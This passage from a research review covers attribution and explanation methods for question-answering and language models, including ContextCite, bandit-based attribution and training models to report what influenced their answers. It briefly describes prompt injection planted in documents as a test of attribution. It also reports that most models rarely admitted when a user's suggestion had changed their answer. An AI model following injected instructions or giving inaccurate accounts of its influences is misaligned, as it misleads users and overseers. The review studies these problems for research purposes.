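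This doesn't make the deletion scores wrong, since a method that looks for words whose removal matters should find them. But a high score shows only that the rationale predicts the effect of deleting words, and passages with missing words are rare outside experiments. Users are more likely to want to know what the model would do if the passage stated a different fact or included an irrelevant paragraph.

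### Realistic changes to the passage

For the question about the Broncos' pants, a researcher could change "white jerseys" to "orange jerseys" and leave the pants white. The edited passage would still be ordinary English. If DCN took its answer from the jerseys, as its extracted rationale suggests, it should now answer "orange".

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, tested attribution methods by making realistic changes to the input. In their opening example, a model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether two films are both documentaries. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the word "documentary" in each film's description, which suggests that the model compared the two. But the model still answered "yes" when Ye and colleagues changed one or both of these words to "romance". The high-scoring words were the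 ones a person would have chosen, but the scores did not predict how the model would behave.

To test a method on many questions, they followed four steps:

1. State a hypothesis about the model, such as "it compares the two films".
2. Write altered versions of the passage and run the model on them to find out whether the hypothesis is true.
3. Apply the attribution method to the original passage only, and add up the scores of the words that the hypothesis concerns. Call the result $f$.
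4. Use $f$ to predict whether the hypothesis is true, by checking whether it is above or below a threshold.

A method does well if its scores on the original passage predict how the model behaves on altered versions, a property called *simulatability*. Ye and colleagues measured it in three settings, using models based on RoBERTa.

HotpotQA contains yes-or-no questions such as "Were Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts both from Germany?" The passage describes Walter as a German physicist and Eyharts as a general in the French Air Force. Ye and colleagues wrote four versions of the passage, one for each combination of "French" and "German". If the answer never changed, the model was not comparing nationalities. The answer changed at least once for 52% of the 50 questions they tested this way. For these questions, $f$ is the total score of the two nationality words.

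*Bridge questions* require the model to find one fact to look up another. One asks what a football statistics federation voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. A model could ignore the father and look for anyone who won a vote that year. To detect this shortcut, Ye and colleagues added a sentence saying that Robert Lewandowski was voted the World's Best Striker in 1992. They wrote two such sentences for each of 50 questions, and the model's answer changed for 56% of the questions. Here $f$ is the share of the question's total score that falls on its main part, which excludes the clause identifying the person. A high share predicts that the added sentence will change the model's answer.

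Ye and colleagues used SQuAD questions with misleading sentences added to the passages, taking from the AddSent data 276 questions that each had more than three approved sentences. The hypothesis is that none of these sentences changes the model's answer. The function $f$ is the total score of the names and numbers in the question, because a model that uses them should detect that the added sentence is about something else.

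### Scores for pairs of words

To answer a question about a passage, a model has to match parts of the question with parts of the passage. A score for a single word can't show what the model matched it with. For example, the answer to one bridge question, about the government position a certain woman held, is "United States Ambassador". The word "Ambassador" would score highly whether the model had identified the woman or had only looked for a government position. Scores for pairs of words can distinguish the two cases. Here, the strongest link ran from "what government position" to "United States Ambassador", which suggests that the model had only looked for a government position. When Ye and colleagues added a sentence about Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, the model gave that position instead.

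Their pair scores come from applying integrated gradients to attention weights instead of word vectors. In a model like BERT, each attention weight links two words. If $A$ contains all these weights and $F$ is the model's output, an existing method called attention attribution computes

$$\text{Attr}(A) = A \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A}\, d\alpha$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each weight is multiplied by its own average gradient. The score for a pair of words is the sum of that pair's products over all layers and attention heads. The baseline is a model with all its attention switched off.

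Attention in the later layers normally depends on what the earlier layers have computed. Ye and colleagues saw that scaling all the layers at once breaks this connection, because it forces every weight to a set value. Their layer-wise version scales the weights of one layer at a time and lets the model compute the rest as usual.

They compared the two attention methods with five others. LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DiffMask score single words. DiffMask does this by learning which words it can mask without changing the model's output much. Archipelago scores pairs of words by masking almost everything else in the text. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions about the model's behaviour.

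| Method | What it scores | Yes-or-no | Bridge | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the commoner outcome | – | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | – | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| LIME | Words | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| SHAP | Words | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Integrated gradients | Words | 72.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| DiffMask | Words | 66.0 | 68.0 | 57.6 |
| Archipelago | Pairs | 56.0 | 62.0 | 58.6 |
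| Attention attribution | Pairs | 66.0 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | Pairs | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

The layer-wise method did best in all three settings, but some of its leads are tiny. It beat SHAP on bridge questions by two percentage points, which is one question out of 50. Its lead of six yes-or-no questions over the best single-word methods is more convincing.

All the accuracies are also somewhat too high, because Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best result on the same questions. They therefore also report the area under the curve (AUC), which needs no threshold. AUC is the chance that $f$ is higher for a random question where the hypothesis is true than for one where it is false, so guessing would give 50%. On yes-or-no questions, the model's confidence had an AUC of 49.8%, yet its accuracy was 64%, 12 points above always predicting the more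 common outcome. Most of that gain probably comes from fitting the threshold. The layer-wise method still had a higher AUC than integrated gradients on these questions, 87.9% compared with 75.2%.

Scoring pairs doesn't guarantee a good result, since Archipelago was among the worst methods everywhere. Ye and colleagues point out that masking nearly the whole text can leave the model with nonsense. The yes-or-no results are also only indirect evidence for pair scores, because Ye and colleagues computed $f$ by adding up every pair that included one of the key words, which discards the information about what each word was paired with. The layer-wise method's advantage on those questions must therefore come mostly from how it measures importance, possibly because it leaves the words intact, while integrated gradients feeds the model vectors that don't correspond to any word.

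The results for integrated gradients matter most for Ramnath and colleagues' 2021 framework, which relies on that method. On SQuAD, integrated gradients reached 61.6% accuracy, only about three points above the model's own confidence. That is close to the accuracy of Mudrakarta and colleagues' rule, which used integrated gradients to predict which AddSent attacks would fool QANet. Two of the three tests also rely on scores for question words, which Ramnath and colleagues' framework doesn't compute.

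When Ye and colleagues changed the order of the paragraphs, the model often changed its answer. They suspect it had learned to expect the answer in certain positions. None of these methods can reveal this kind of behaviour, because they score only words or pairs of words.

### The cost of the test

Someone has to write the realistic changes for a test, so evaluating a method still takes some of the manual work that adversarial data requires. For the yes-or-no questions, Ye and colleagues looked through 61 examples to find 50 they could use, marked the key words by hand and chose the replacements. For the bridge questions, they wrote 100 misleading sentences. The SQuAD test took little new writing only because Jia and Liang had already paid crowdworkers for the sentences. Each setting also needed its own hypothesis and way of computing $f$.

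Testing a method this way is still much less work than building a large adversarial dataset. Once a method has passed for one kind of question, a researcher can apply it to new questions of that kind without testing every explanation. But a new kind of question would require a new test, and 50 examples are too few to distinguish methods of similar quality.

### Whether explanations help people spot wrong answers

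Ye and colleagues used a formula to turn explanations into predictions, while other researchers have asked people to use the explanations. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people decide when to trust an answer. The system searched Wikipedia for passages and marked an answer in one of them. Each participant judged 40 answers, half of them wrong, gaining 15 cents for each correct answer they accepted and losing 15 cents for each wrong one.

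The study had seven conditions with 75 participants each. Some received only the answer, and others also heard how confident the system was. The rest received the confidence and evidence, either as speech or on a screen. The evidence was the sentence containing the answer, the whole paragraph, or a one-sentence summary written by the researchers.

| What participants received | Correct decisions (%) |
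|---|---|
| Answer only, spoken | 57.2 |
| Answer and confidence, spoken | 68.1 |
| With paragraph, spoken | 70.4 |
| With summary, spoken | 71.3 |
| With sentence, spoken | 75.6 |
| With sentence, on screen | 74.7 |
| With paragraph, on screen | 77.6 |

Evidence helped, but in speech, only the single sentence was significantly better than confidence alone. Much of the improvement came from participants accepting more of the correct answers. They still accepted 30% of the wrong answers with the paragraph on screen, compared with 40% with confidence alone.

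Participants' most common mistake was to accept evidence that sounded relevant but didn't answer the question. Between 30% and 35% of errors came from words shared by the question and the evidence. For a question about the number of teams in baseball's National League, the system answered 30, and the evidence began "A total of 30 teams play in the National League". The evidence then mentioned the American League and gave the correct figure of 15 teams in each league. Many participants still accepted 30, so word overlap can mislead people much as it misleads models.

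Participants were poor judges of how much the explanations helped them. At least 80% called the information helpful in every condition except the one with only the answer. These ratings hardly differed between conditions, although the accuracies did. Even with only the answer, half of the participants said it helped.

The study probably overstates the benefit a little, because González and colleagues left out questions where the answer was right but the evidence didn't support it. They also didn't test showing confidence alone on screen, so comparing confidence alone with on-screen evidence mixes the effect of the evidence with the effect of reading.

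More importantly, the study, like other tests of usefulness, doesn't test faithfulness. The system displayed the sentence that contained its answer, whether or not that sentence was the reason for choosing it. A rationale that faithfully showed a bad reason might also be useful, but by letting readers see that the model had gone wrong.

González and colleagues note that in earlier experiments on sentiment and law-school admission questions, explanations helped people no more than the model's confidence did. They suggest this was because those explanations only highlighted text that people could already see, whereas their own gave participants new information. If so, a rationale made of highlighted words in a SQuAD passage may help less than their results suggest, because the reader already has the passage.

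*QED* (2020) describes a study in which raters saw a question, a passage and a proposed answer, sometimes with highlighting, and judged whether the answer was correct. According to González and colleagues, the highlighting improved the raters' accuracy only marginally. The QED researchers made the highlighting by hand to imitate a model that reasons in steps, so the result shows what such a model's explanations might achieve rather than what any existing method does.

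### A language model as the reader

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth replaced the human reader with a language model. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, each pair about a single passage. A judge, GPT-5-mini, saw one question and a smaller model's answer to it. The judge then predicted the smaller model's answer to the other question, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with it. The improvement measures how useful the explanation was.

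Three kinds of explanation came from an attribution method that alters parts of the input and measures the effect on the answer. A template turned the results into text by naming the most important sentence, the most important word, or both. For a fourth kind, another language model rewrote the results as a fluent sentence. The smaller model wrote the remaining two, one as a justification after answering and the other as step-by-step reasoning beforehand. The table gives the improvement in exact matches, in percentage points.

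| Explanation | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Fluent rewriting | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Justification after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Reasoning before answering helped the judge most, followed by the most important sentence from the passage. Both may have helped without revealing how the model works, because the published prompts give the judge both questions and the first answer but not the passage. Any explanation that quotes or paraphrases the passage thus supplies facts the judge needs to answer the second question itself.

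Hong and Roth tested part of this concern by giving the judge a random sentence from the passage. For Llama-3, this improved the judge's predictions by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 points for the most important sentence. The choice of sentence clearly mattered, but the best sentence for predicting the model could be the one that is most informative about the passage.

Another of their experiments suggests that most of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning comes from such information. They gave the judge one model's reasoning and had it predict a different model's answers. Qwen2.5's own reasoning improved predictions of its answers by 22.3 points, and Mistral's reasoning improved them by 21.8. If the reasoning mainly revealed the habits of the model that wrote it, another model's reasoning should have been much less useful. Llama-3 had the largest gap, with 24.0 points from its own reasoning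 and 19.0 from Mistral's.

The results also depend on the judge. Giving the judge the most important word as well as the most important sentence roughly halved the benefit for Llama-3. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the benefit of the sentence for Llama-3 fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while the benefit of step-by-step reasoning remained high at 17.9 points. Hong and Roth do not establish how closely a language model's predictions match those that people would make.

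In a further test, they trained a small student model to imitate the answers of each larger model, with or without its explanations. If the explanations contained something general about the larger model, they should have made the student a better imitator. Step-by-step reasoning raised the student's score by 15.3 points for Llama-3 and 3.3 for Mistral. The most important sentence, which had helped the judge a lot, changed the student's score by between −1.0 and 0.2 points. The two tests therefore lead to different conclusions about whether this kind of attribution is useful. The student received the passage with each new question, so it had less to gain from a quoted sentence than the judge did.

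The usefulness of single-word scores also varies greatly between tests. They were almost worthless to the judge, but in Ye and colleagues' experiments the better ones predicted the model's behaviour in about two-thirds to three-quarters of cases. Ye and colleagues had chosen in advance which words to examine, and their alterations tested exactly the behaviour that those words should reveal. The judge, by contrast, had to predict the model's answer to an unrelated question. For "Who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805?", the most important word was "Arthur", part of the answer "Arthur Woolf". Knowing this does little to help predict how the model will answer a question about something else in the passage.

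## Attributing generated answers to their context

A language model writes its answer one token at a time instead of marking a span in a passage, so it can paraphrase the passage, combine several documents, or state a fact from its training that none of them contain. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *context attribution* for the task of finding which parts of the supplied text led to such an answer. It defines a context attribution method as one that scores how important each part of the context was to the response.

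They call these parts *sources*. A source can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a word, but they mostly use sentences. Scoring sentences doesn't show which part of a sentence mattered, but a long prompt has far fewer sentences than words to test. Deleting a whole sentence also leaves the remaining text grammatical, so the altered input is less strange than a passage with missing words.

### Measuring a change in written text

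Ramnath and colleagues' 2021 framework deletes words until the model marks a different span. This rule is hard to apply to generated answers, because a model can express the same answer in many ways. After a deletion, "white" might become "The pants were white", which is still the same answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore keep the original response fixed and measure how its probability changes. For a response $R$ with tokens $r_1, \ldots, r_n$, a context $C$ and a question $Q$, that probability is

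$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

If removing a source makes the response much less probable, the source likely contributed to it. But the probability also falls if the removal only changes how the model words the same answer.

A long response can contain several claims that depend on different sources. To attribute one statement, Cohen-Wang and colleagues multiply only the probabilities of its tokens and keep the preceding text of the response unchanged. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader highlight the claim to check, such as "They deserve to know what they are eating" in an answer about labelling genetically modified food. The system first identifies "they" as consumers, then looks for passages that support the claim.

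LAQuer performs *corroborative* attribution, which looks for text that supports a statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues want *contributive* attribution, which looks for text that caused the model to write it. The results can differ. If a model misreads the 2016 minimum wage as the 2015 figure, nothing in the context supports its answer, but a contributive method should still return the sentence the model misread. Conversely, a sentence can fully support an answer that the model would have given without it.

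### Removing one source at a time

The simplest contributive method is *leave-one-out*, which removes each source in turn and measures the fall in the log probability of the response:

$$\text{score}_j = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus s_j, Q)$$

This is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale, with a single source as the rationale. A context of 98 sentences takes 99 runs of the model, one with the full context and 98 with a single sentence removed.

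Like other deletion tests, leave-one-out can miss repeated evidence. Suppose the question is what color pants the Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50, and the context has three sentences:

1. The Broncos wore white jerseys and white pants in Super Bowl 50.
2. Photographs of the game show Denver's players in white pants.
3. The game took place in Santa Clara.

The model responds, "They wore white pants." The table gives invented probabilities for this response. The third sentence doesn't affect the probability, so each row holds with or without it. The last column gives the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

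| Sentences about the pants in the context | Probability of the response | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.953 | 3 |
| Only 1 | 0.881 | 2 |
| Only 2 | 0.881 | 2 |
| Neither | 0.047 | −3 |

Removing either sentence 1 or sentence 2 alone lowers the log probability by only 0.08, so each looks almost irrelevant, but removing both lowers it by 3.

### Fitting a formula to random removals

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes several sources at once:

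1. Keep or remove each source at random, with equal probability, and repeat this to get a set of altered contexts.
2. Run the model on each altered context and record the log-odds of the original response.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which sources are present.
4. Use the formula's coefficients as the scores.

The formula is called a *surrogate model* because it stands in for the language model:

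$$\hat{g}(v) = b + \sum_j w_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if source $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the source's score. The formula predicts log-odds because they can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

The three sentences in the example have only eight combinations, so the method could try each combination once. The log-odds average 2.5 with sentence 1 and −0.5 without it, and the difference gives sentence 1 a score of 3. Sentence 2 also gets 3, sentence 3 gets 0, and the constant $b$ is −2.

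Leave-one-out, measured in log-odds, would give the first two sentences only 1 each. The surrogate gives them more because half of its runs lack the other copy of the evidence. Its predictions are still wrong for every combination, with 4 instead of 3 for the full context, 1 instead of 2 when one of the two sentences is present, and −2 instead of −3 when neither is. A simple sum can't represent the fact that either sentence is nearly enough on its own.

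Random removal takes out half the sources on average, so the scores measure how the model behaves with half of its context missing, which may differ from how it behaved with the full prompt.

Trying every combination soon becomes impossible. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and therefore about $3 \times 10^{29}$ combinations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32. Ordinary fitting can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 measurements, so they used LASSO, which adds a penalty for large coefficients:

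$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g(v_i) - \hat{g}(v_i)\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The first term is the average squared error of the predictions over $n$ altered contexts, where $g(v_i)$ is the measured log-odds. The second term pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, which works when only a few sources matter. To check this condition, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sources whose removal changed a statement's probability by at least a factor of two. The number was usually small, even in long contexts. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the response, and their effects were nearly additive, as the linear formula assumes.

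ContextCite is essentially LIME applied to whole sources and generated answers. Like LIME, it is post hoc, and it needs no adversarial test set or human rationales.

### How well the scores predict removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores in two ways. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the fall in the log probability of the response. They also removed new random sets of sentences, added up the scores of the sentences that remained, and checked whether these sums ranked the contexts in the same order as the actual probabilities did.

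The ContextCite experiments used two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that need several documents, and news summaries. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention weights and semantic similarity. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, which is another reason not to assume that attention weights are a rationale.

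Both evaluations favour methods based on removal, and the second uses the same kind of random removals that ContextCite learns from. A more independent test used *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document to control the model's response. The researchers planted the instructions themselves, so when a response followed them, they knew the cause. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But an injected command is an unusually strong influence, and ordinary evidence may be harder to find.

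### Choosing removals with a bandit method

Random removals can waste runs on sources that earlier runs have already shown to be irrelevant. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, choose each removal in light of the previous results. A *bandit problem* is one in which a person repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and must balance trying new options against using those that have done well. The researchers treat each source as an option and use a standard solution called Thompson sampling:

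1. Start with a wide range of plausible weights for every source.
2. Draw one weight at random from each source's range, and keep the sources whose drawn weights are positive.
3. Run the model on those sources and record the average log probability of the original response's tokens.
4. Update the ranges and repeat from step 2 until the runs are used up.

When a source's effect is uncertain, the method sometimes draws a positive weight for it and sometimes a negative one, so it tests the response both with and without that source. A source that has clearly helped stays in the context almost every time. Each source's final score is the centre of its range of weights.

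Pan and colleagues used 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. After removing the three highest-scoring sentences, they measured how similar the model's output was to the original response, so a lower number is better. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA.

| Method | 20 runs | 40 runs | 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.464 | 0.421 | 0.418 |
| SHAP | 0.598 | 0.471 | 0.444 |
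| ContextCite | 0.549 | 0.537 | 0.529 |

The bandit method did better with 40 runs than SHAP did with 60. Pan and colleagues report that their method needs up to 30% fewer runs for the same quality. The advantage was smaller on TyDi QA, where the bandit method scored 0.378 with 40 runs and SHAP scored 0.379 with 60. On news summaries, SHAP with 60 runs was slightly better.

The comparison with ContextCite is less fair, because its official version fits its formula to a different measure of the model's output. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that ContextCite and SHAP may be better when the number of runs isn't limited, and that their own method can settle on a poor solution. Repeated evidence could cause this. Once both sentences about the Broncos' pants had positive weights, the method would usually keep both and rarely test what happens without them.

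In a smaller test on 200 HotpotQA questions, the bandit method's top sentence was among those people had marked as supporting evidence for 78% of questions, compared with 68% for SHAP and 5.5% for random selection. These figures measure plausibility, while the removal tests come closer to measuring faithfulness.

### Influence through earlier sentences

A model that reasons in steps can base its final answer mostly on its own earlier sentences. Suppose a prompt says that Ann has three boxes of four pens each and that she gives away two pens. The model writes "Ann has 12 pens" and then "She has 10 left." If a researcher removes the sentence about the boxes but keeps "Ann has 12 pens", the final answer is still highly probable. Attributing only the last sentence to the prompt would therefore give nearly all the credit to the statement that Ann gave away two pens.

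Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, solve this by also scoring how much each generated sentence depended on the earlier ones. They get the scores from an ordinary attribution method, replace negative scores with zero, and divide the rest so that the shares for each generated sentence add up to one. The result is an *attribution graph*, in which arrows run from earlier sentences to later ones and $w(h, g)$ is the share of sentence $g$ that comes from sentence $h$.

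The total influence of a prompt sentence $p$ on a generated sentence $g$ is its direct share plus whatever it contributed through earlier generated sentences:

$$a_p(g) = w(p, g) + \sum_{h} w(h, g)\, a_p(h)$$

Suppose "Ann has 12 pens" depends equally on the two sentences about boxes and pens, with a share of 0.5 each. The final sentence depends on "Ann has 12 pens" with a share of 0.6 and on the prompt sentence about the pens given away with a share of 0.4. The sentences about boxes and pens then each receive 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the sentence about the pens given away receives 0.4. Without the graph, only the sentence about the pens given away would receive any credit.

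Walker and Ewetz tested graphs built from five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and sentence removal, on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. The graphs improved this measure by an average of 11% on two datasets and 16% on a set of mathematics problems. One of the two datasets, MorehopQA, requires several reasoning steps, and the other requires the model to list some of the facts in the prompt.

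The graph version scored better in all 80 main comparisons, but the gains varied. On MorehopQA with the larger Qwen model, the score for sentence removal improved from 0.305 to 0.230, where lower is better. The score for integrated gradients improved only from 0.395 to 0.361.

Another test on the mathematics problems measured how evenly the scores covered the sentences needed for the solution. The average gain was 40%, although a few combinations of model and method did slightly worse. This test gives weaker evidence of faithfulness because it assumes the model should depend about equally on every sentence a person would need.

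Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction, not a direct account of the model's internal computation. Discarding negative scores hides any sentence that made the output less likely. Making the shares add up to one also hides cases where the prompt hardly mattered, because the shares account for the whole answer even when removing any sentence barely changes the probability. The graph therefore can't show that the model wrote something from memory. For a one-sentence answer, it gives the same explanation as the method it is built from.

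### When the model already knows the answer

If a model learned the color of the Broncos' pants in training, it may give the same response with or without the passage. A removal method will then give every source a score near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues intend this, because an answer from memory shouldn't be attributed to the context. But a score near zero doesn't distinguish this case from one where the source is irrelevant or another source repeats it.

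In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied this problem by controlling what the models had learned. They used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. Three passages came from documents they used to fine-tune the models, and three from documents they held out. They applied four attribution methods, including ContextCite, to Llama 3 8B and two Qwen 3 models before and after fine-tuning.

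The rankings of the passages changed considerably. Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical and the top positions count most. Scores tended to fall after fine-tuning for the three methods that use the probability of the response, but changed only slightly for the fourth, TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal vectors.

Trinh and colleagues then tested whether the scores could distinguish the passages used in fine-tuning from the others. Accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the best result was 52%.

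Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods give unfaithful attributions when the context repeats information already in the model's weights. This conclusion depends on what the scores are supposed to measure. They want a passage that supports the correct answer to keep its score whether or not the weights contain the same information. But if a fine-tuned model no longer needs the passage, the passage's effect on the answer has fallen, and a contributive score should fall with it. Fine-tuning can also change a model in other ways, so a second model fine-tuned on unrelated text would show how much of the shift in rankings is due to the new knowledge.

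The near-chance result is also less surprising given that, for that test, Trinh and colleagues kept only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context. None of the six passages was necessary for those answers, so removing one would reveal little about where the answer came from.

The study shows that a low score is a poor reason to discard a passage. Some passages were also sufficient without being necessary. For Qwen 3 32B before fine-tuning, the three passages that a method called TracLLM ranked highest improved accuracy as much as all six did. Removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, so the other three must have contained much of the same information.

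A researcher can partly resolve the ambiguity by running the model once more without any of the context. If the response is still highly probable, the model could have produced it from memory. But this doesn't show whether the model used memory or the context to produce the answer when it had both.

### What access the methods need

Methods that remove sources don't need the model's weights, but most need the probability that the model assigns to a response supplied by the researcher. Some companies that sell access to their models don't provide these probabilities. A researcher who can see only the answers can remove a source, ask the question several more times, and count how often the original answer returns.

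Attribution can be much faster with access to the model's weights. *MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) describes a method that uses 90 labelled examples to find the attention heads that focus on evidence, then uses those heads to locate the evidence for new answers. The method took 2.2 seconds per answer, while prompting the same model to cite its evidence took 15.7 seconds. The evaluation measured whether the method found text and images that support the answer, so its good results don't show that this evidence caused the answer. One version of LAQuer also needs the weights, because it compares the model's internal vectors for words in the answer with those for words in the sources.

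| Method | Access needed | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Output probabilities | One per source, plus one |
| ContextCite | Output probabilities | 32 to 256 in the tests |
| Bandit method | Output probabilities | 20 to 60 in the main tests |
| Attribution graph | Depends on the attribution method used | Increases with the length of the answer |
| *MULTATTNATTRIB* | Model weights | One |
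| Repeating the question without a source | Answers only | Several per source |
| Asking the model | Answers only | At most one extra |

### Asking the model

Asking a model which source it used is the easiest option, but the answer can be wrong. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested this on 200 yes-or-no questions about controversial subjects, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. The full dataset has about nine documents per question, some arguing for "yes" and others for "no". Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B to name the document whose removal would change its decision the most, then removed each document in turn and measured the change in the probability of "yes".

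The model named the right document on 26% of the questions. Random guessing among nine documents would be right about 11% of the time, so the model's reports were better than chance but usually wrong.

The leave-one-out standard may make the model look somewhat worse than it is. Naphade reports that giving this model all the documents changed its probability of "yes" by less than one percentage point on average. Removing a single document may often change it even less, and tiny differences could then decide which document counts as the most influential. Documents that repeat the same argument add to the problem.

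*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang et al., 2026) counts a source as influential only if it changed the answer, and so ignores tiny differences. In the paper's largest test, a model received a question with a suggestion such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The model had to end its answer with a line naming any information the answer depended on, or "none". The researchers then asked the question four more times without the suggestion.

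They counted the suggestion as influential if the model answered X with it but gave X at most once in four repeats without it. They counted it as not influential if the model did not answer X with the suggestion, or if it gave X in at least three of the repeats. They excluded the remaining cases.

They scored the reports by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the percentage of influential suggestions that the model reported and the percentage of other suggestions that it correctly left out. A model that always or never names the suggestion scores 50%. Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 50% and 66% on 1,708 questions. The table shows five of these models, along with one open model before and after the training that Zhou and colleagues developed.

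| Model | Reported influential suggestions (%) | Wrongly reported other suggestions (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 2 | 54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17 | 4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 23 | 66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71 | 65 | 53 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 6 | 1 | 53 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 68 | 10 | 79 |

Most of the models rarely reported it when a suggestion had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini often did, but it attributed its answer to the suggestion almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference.

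### Training models to report their influences

The training method of Zhou and colleagues is called CREDIT. It uses the model's own behaviour to correct its reports:

1. The model answers a question with some extra information and reports what it depended on.
2. The researchers repeat the question without the information to find out whether it was influential.
3. A program rewrites only the final report to match the result, leaving the reasoning and the answer unchanged.
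4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the corrected examples.

The examples don't need human labels. On a test set of 105 questions, four open models reached a balanced accuracy of 85% to 90%. On the 1,708 questions, the three main models scored 79% to 81%, and these scores are the fairer ones to compare with those of the commercial models.

A simple rule could explain part of this success. Naming the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it would give a balanced accuracy between 76% and 89%, because models rarely give the suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. A harder test includes only answers that agree with the suggestion, so the rule can score no better than 50%. The three main trained models scored 69% to 82% on this test, so they had learned to do more than detect agreement.

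The researchers also tried training Qwen3-8B to mention a suggestion's influence in its reasoning. Balanced accuracy reached 74% in the reasoning but stayed at 50%, the level of chance, in the final answer, so a user who sees only the final answer still couldn't tell whether the suggestion had influenced it.

CREDIT's results also depend on the kinds of information used in training. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on user suggestions, its accuracy in reporting the influence of web search results fell from 72% to 53%. Training on four kinds of information raised that accuracy to 84% and helped with some kinds the model had not seen in training. For notes in the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions to the model, accuracy rose only from 62% to 63%.

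The trained Qwen3-8B still made mistakes in about one in six responses. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 cases in which it wrongly credited a piece of information, and in 48 of them it would have given the same answer without it. When the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information and the influential one was another AI's answer, the trained Qwen models reported it only 8% to 9% of the time.

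CREDIT builds an explanation component into the model, so Ramnath and colleagues' objection to such components applies here too. Its reports describe the fine-tuned model, which can behave differently from the original. Wrong suggestions turned 51% of one DeepSeek model's correct answers into wrong ones before training and 40% afterwards. For the Qwen models, the figure changed by at most one percentage point. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured influence again after training, using each trained model's own answers.

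Unlike earlier components that learned from human rationales, this one is trained with rewards for reports that match the model's behaviour, not for ones that people would find sensible. But as with FiD-Ex, the report comes after the answer and plays no part in producing it. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the model can observe its own reasoning. The model may have learned to estimate from the question and the extra information whether it would have been able to answer.

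They still treat removing one piece of information at a time and repeating the question as the reference standard, and recommend this check when the stakes are high. With four repeats for each piece, a prompt with six documents would take 24 extra runs, whereas a trained model produces its report along with the answer.
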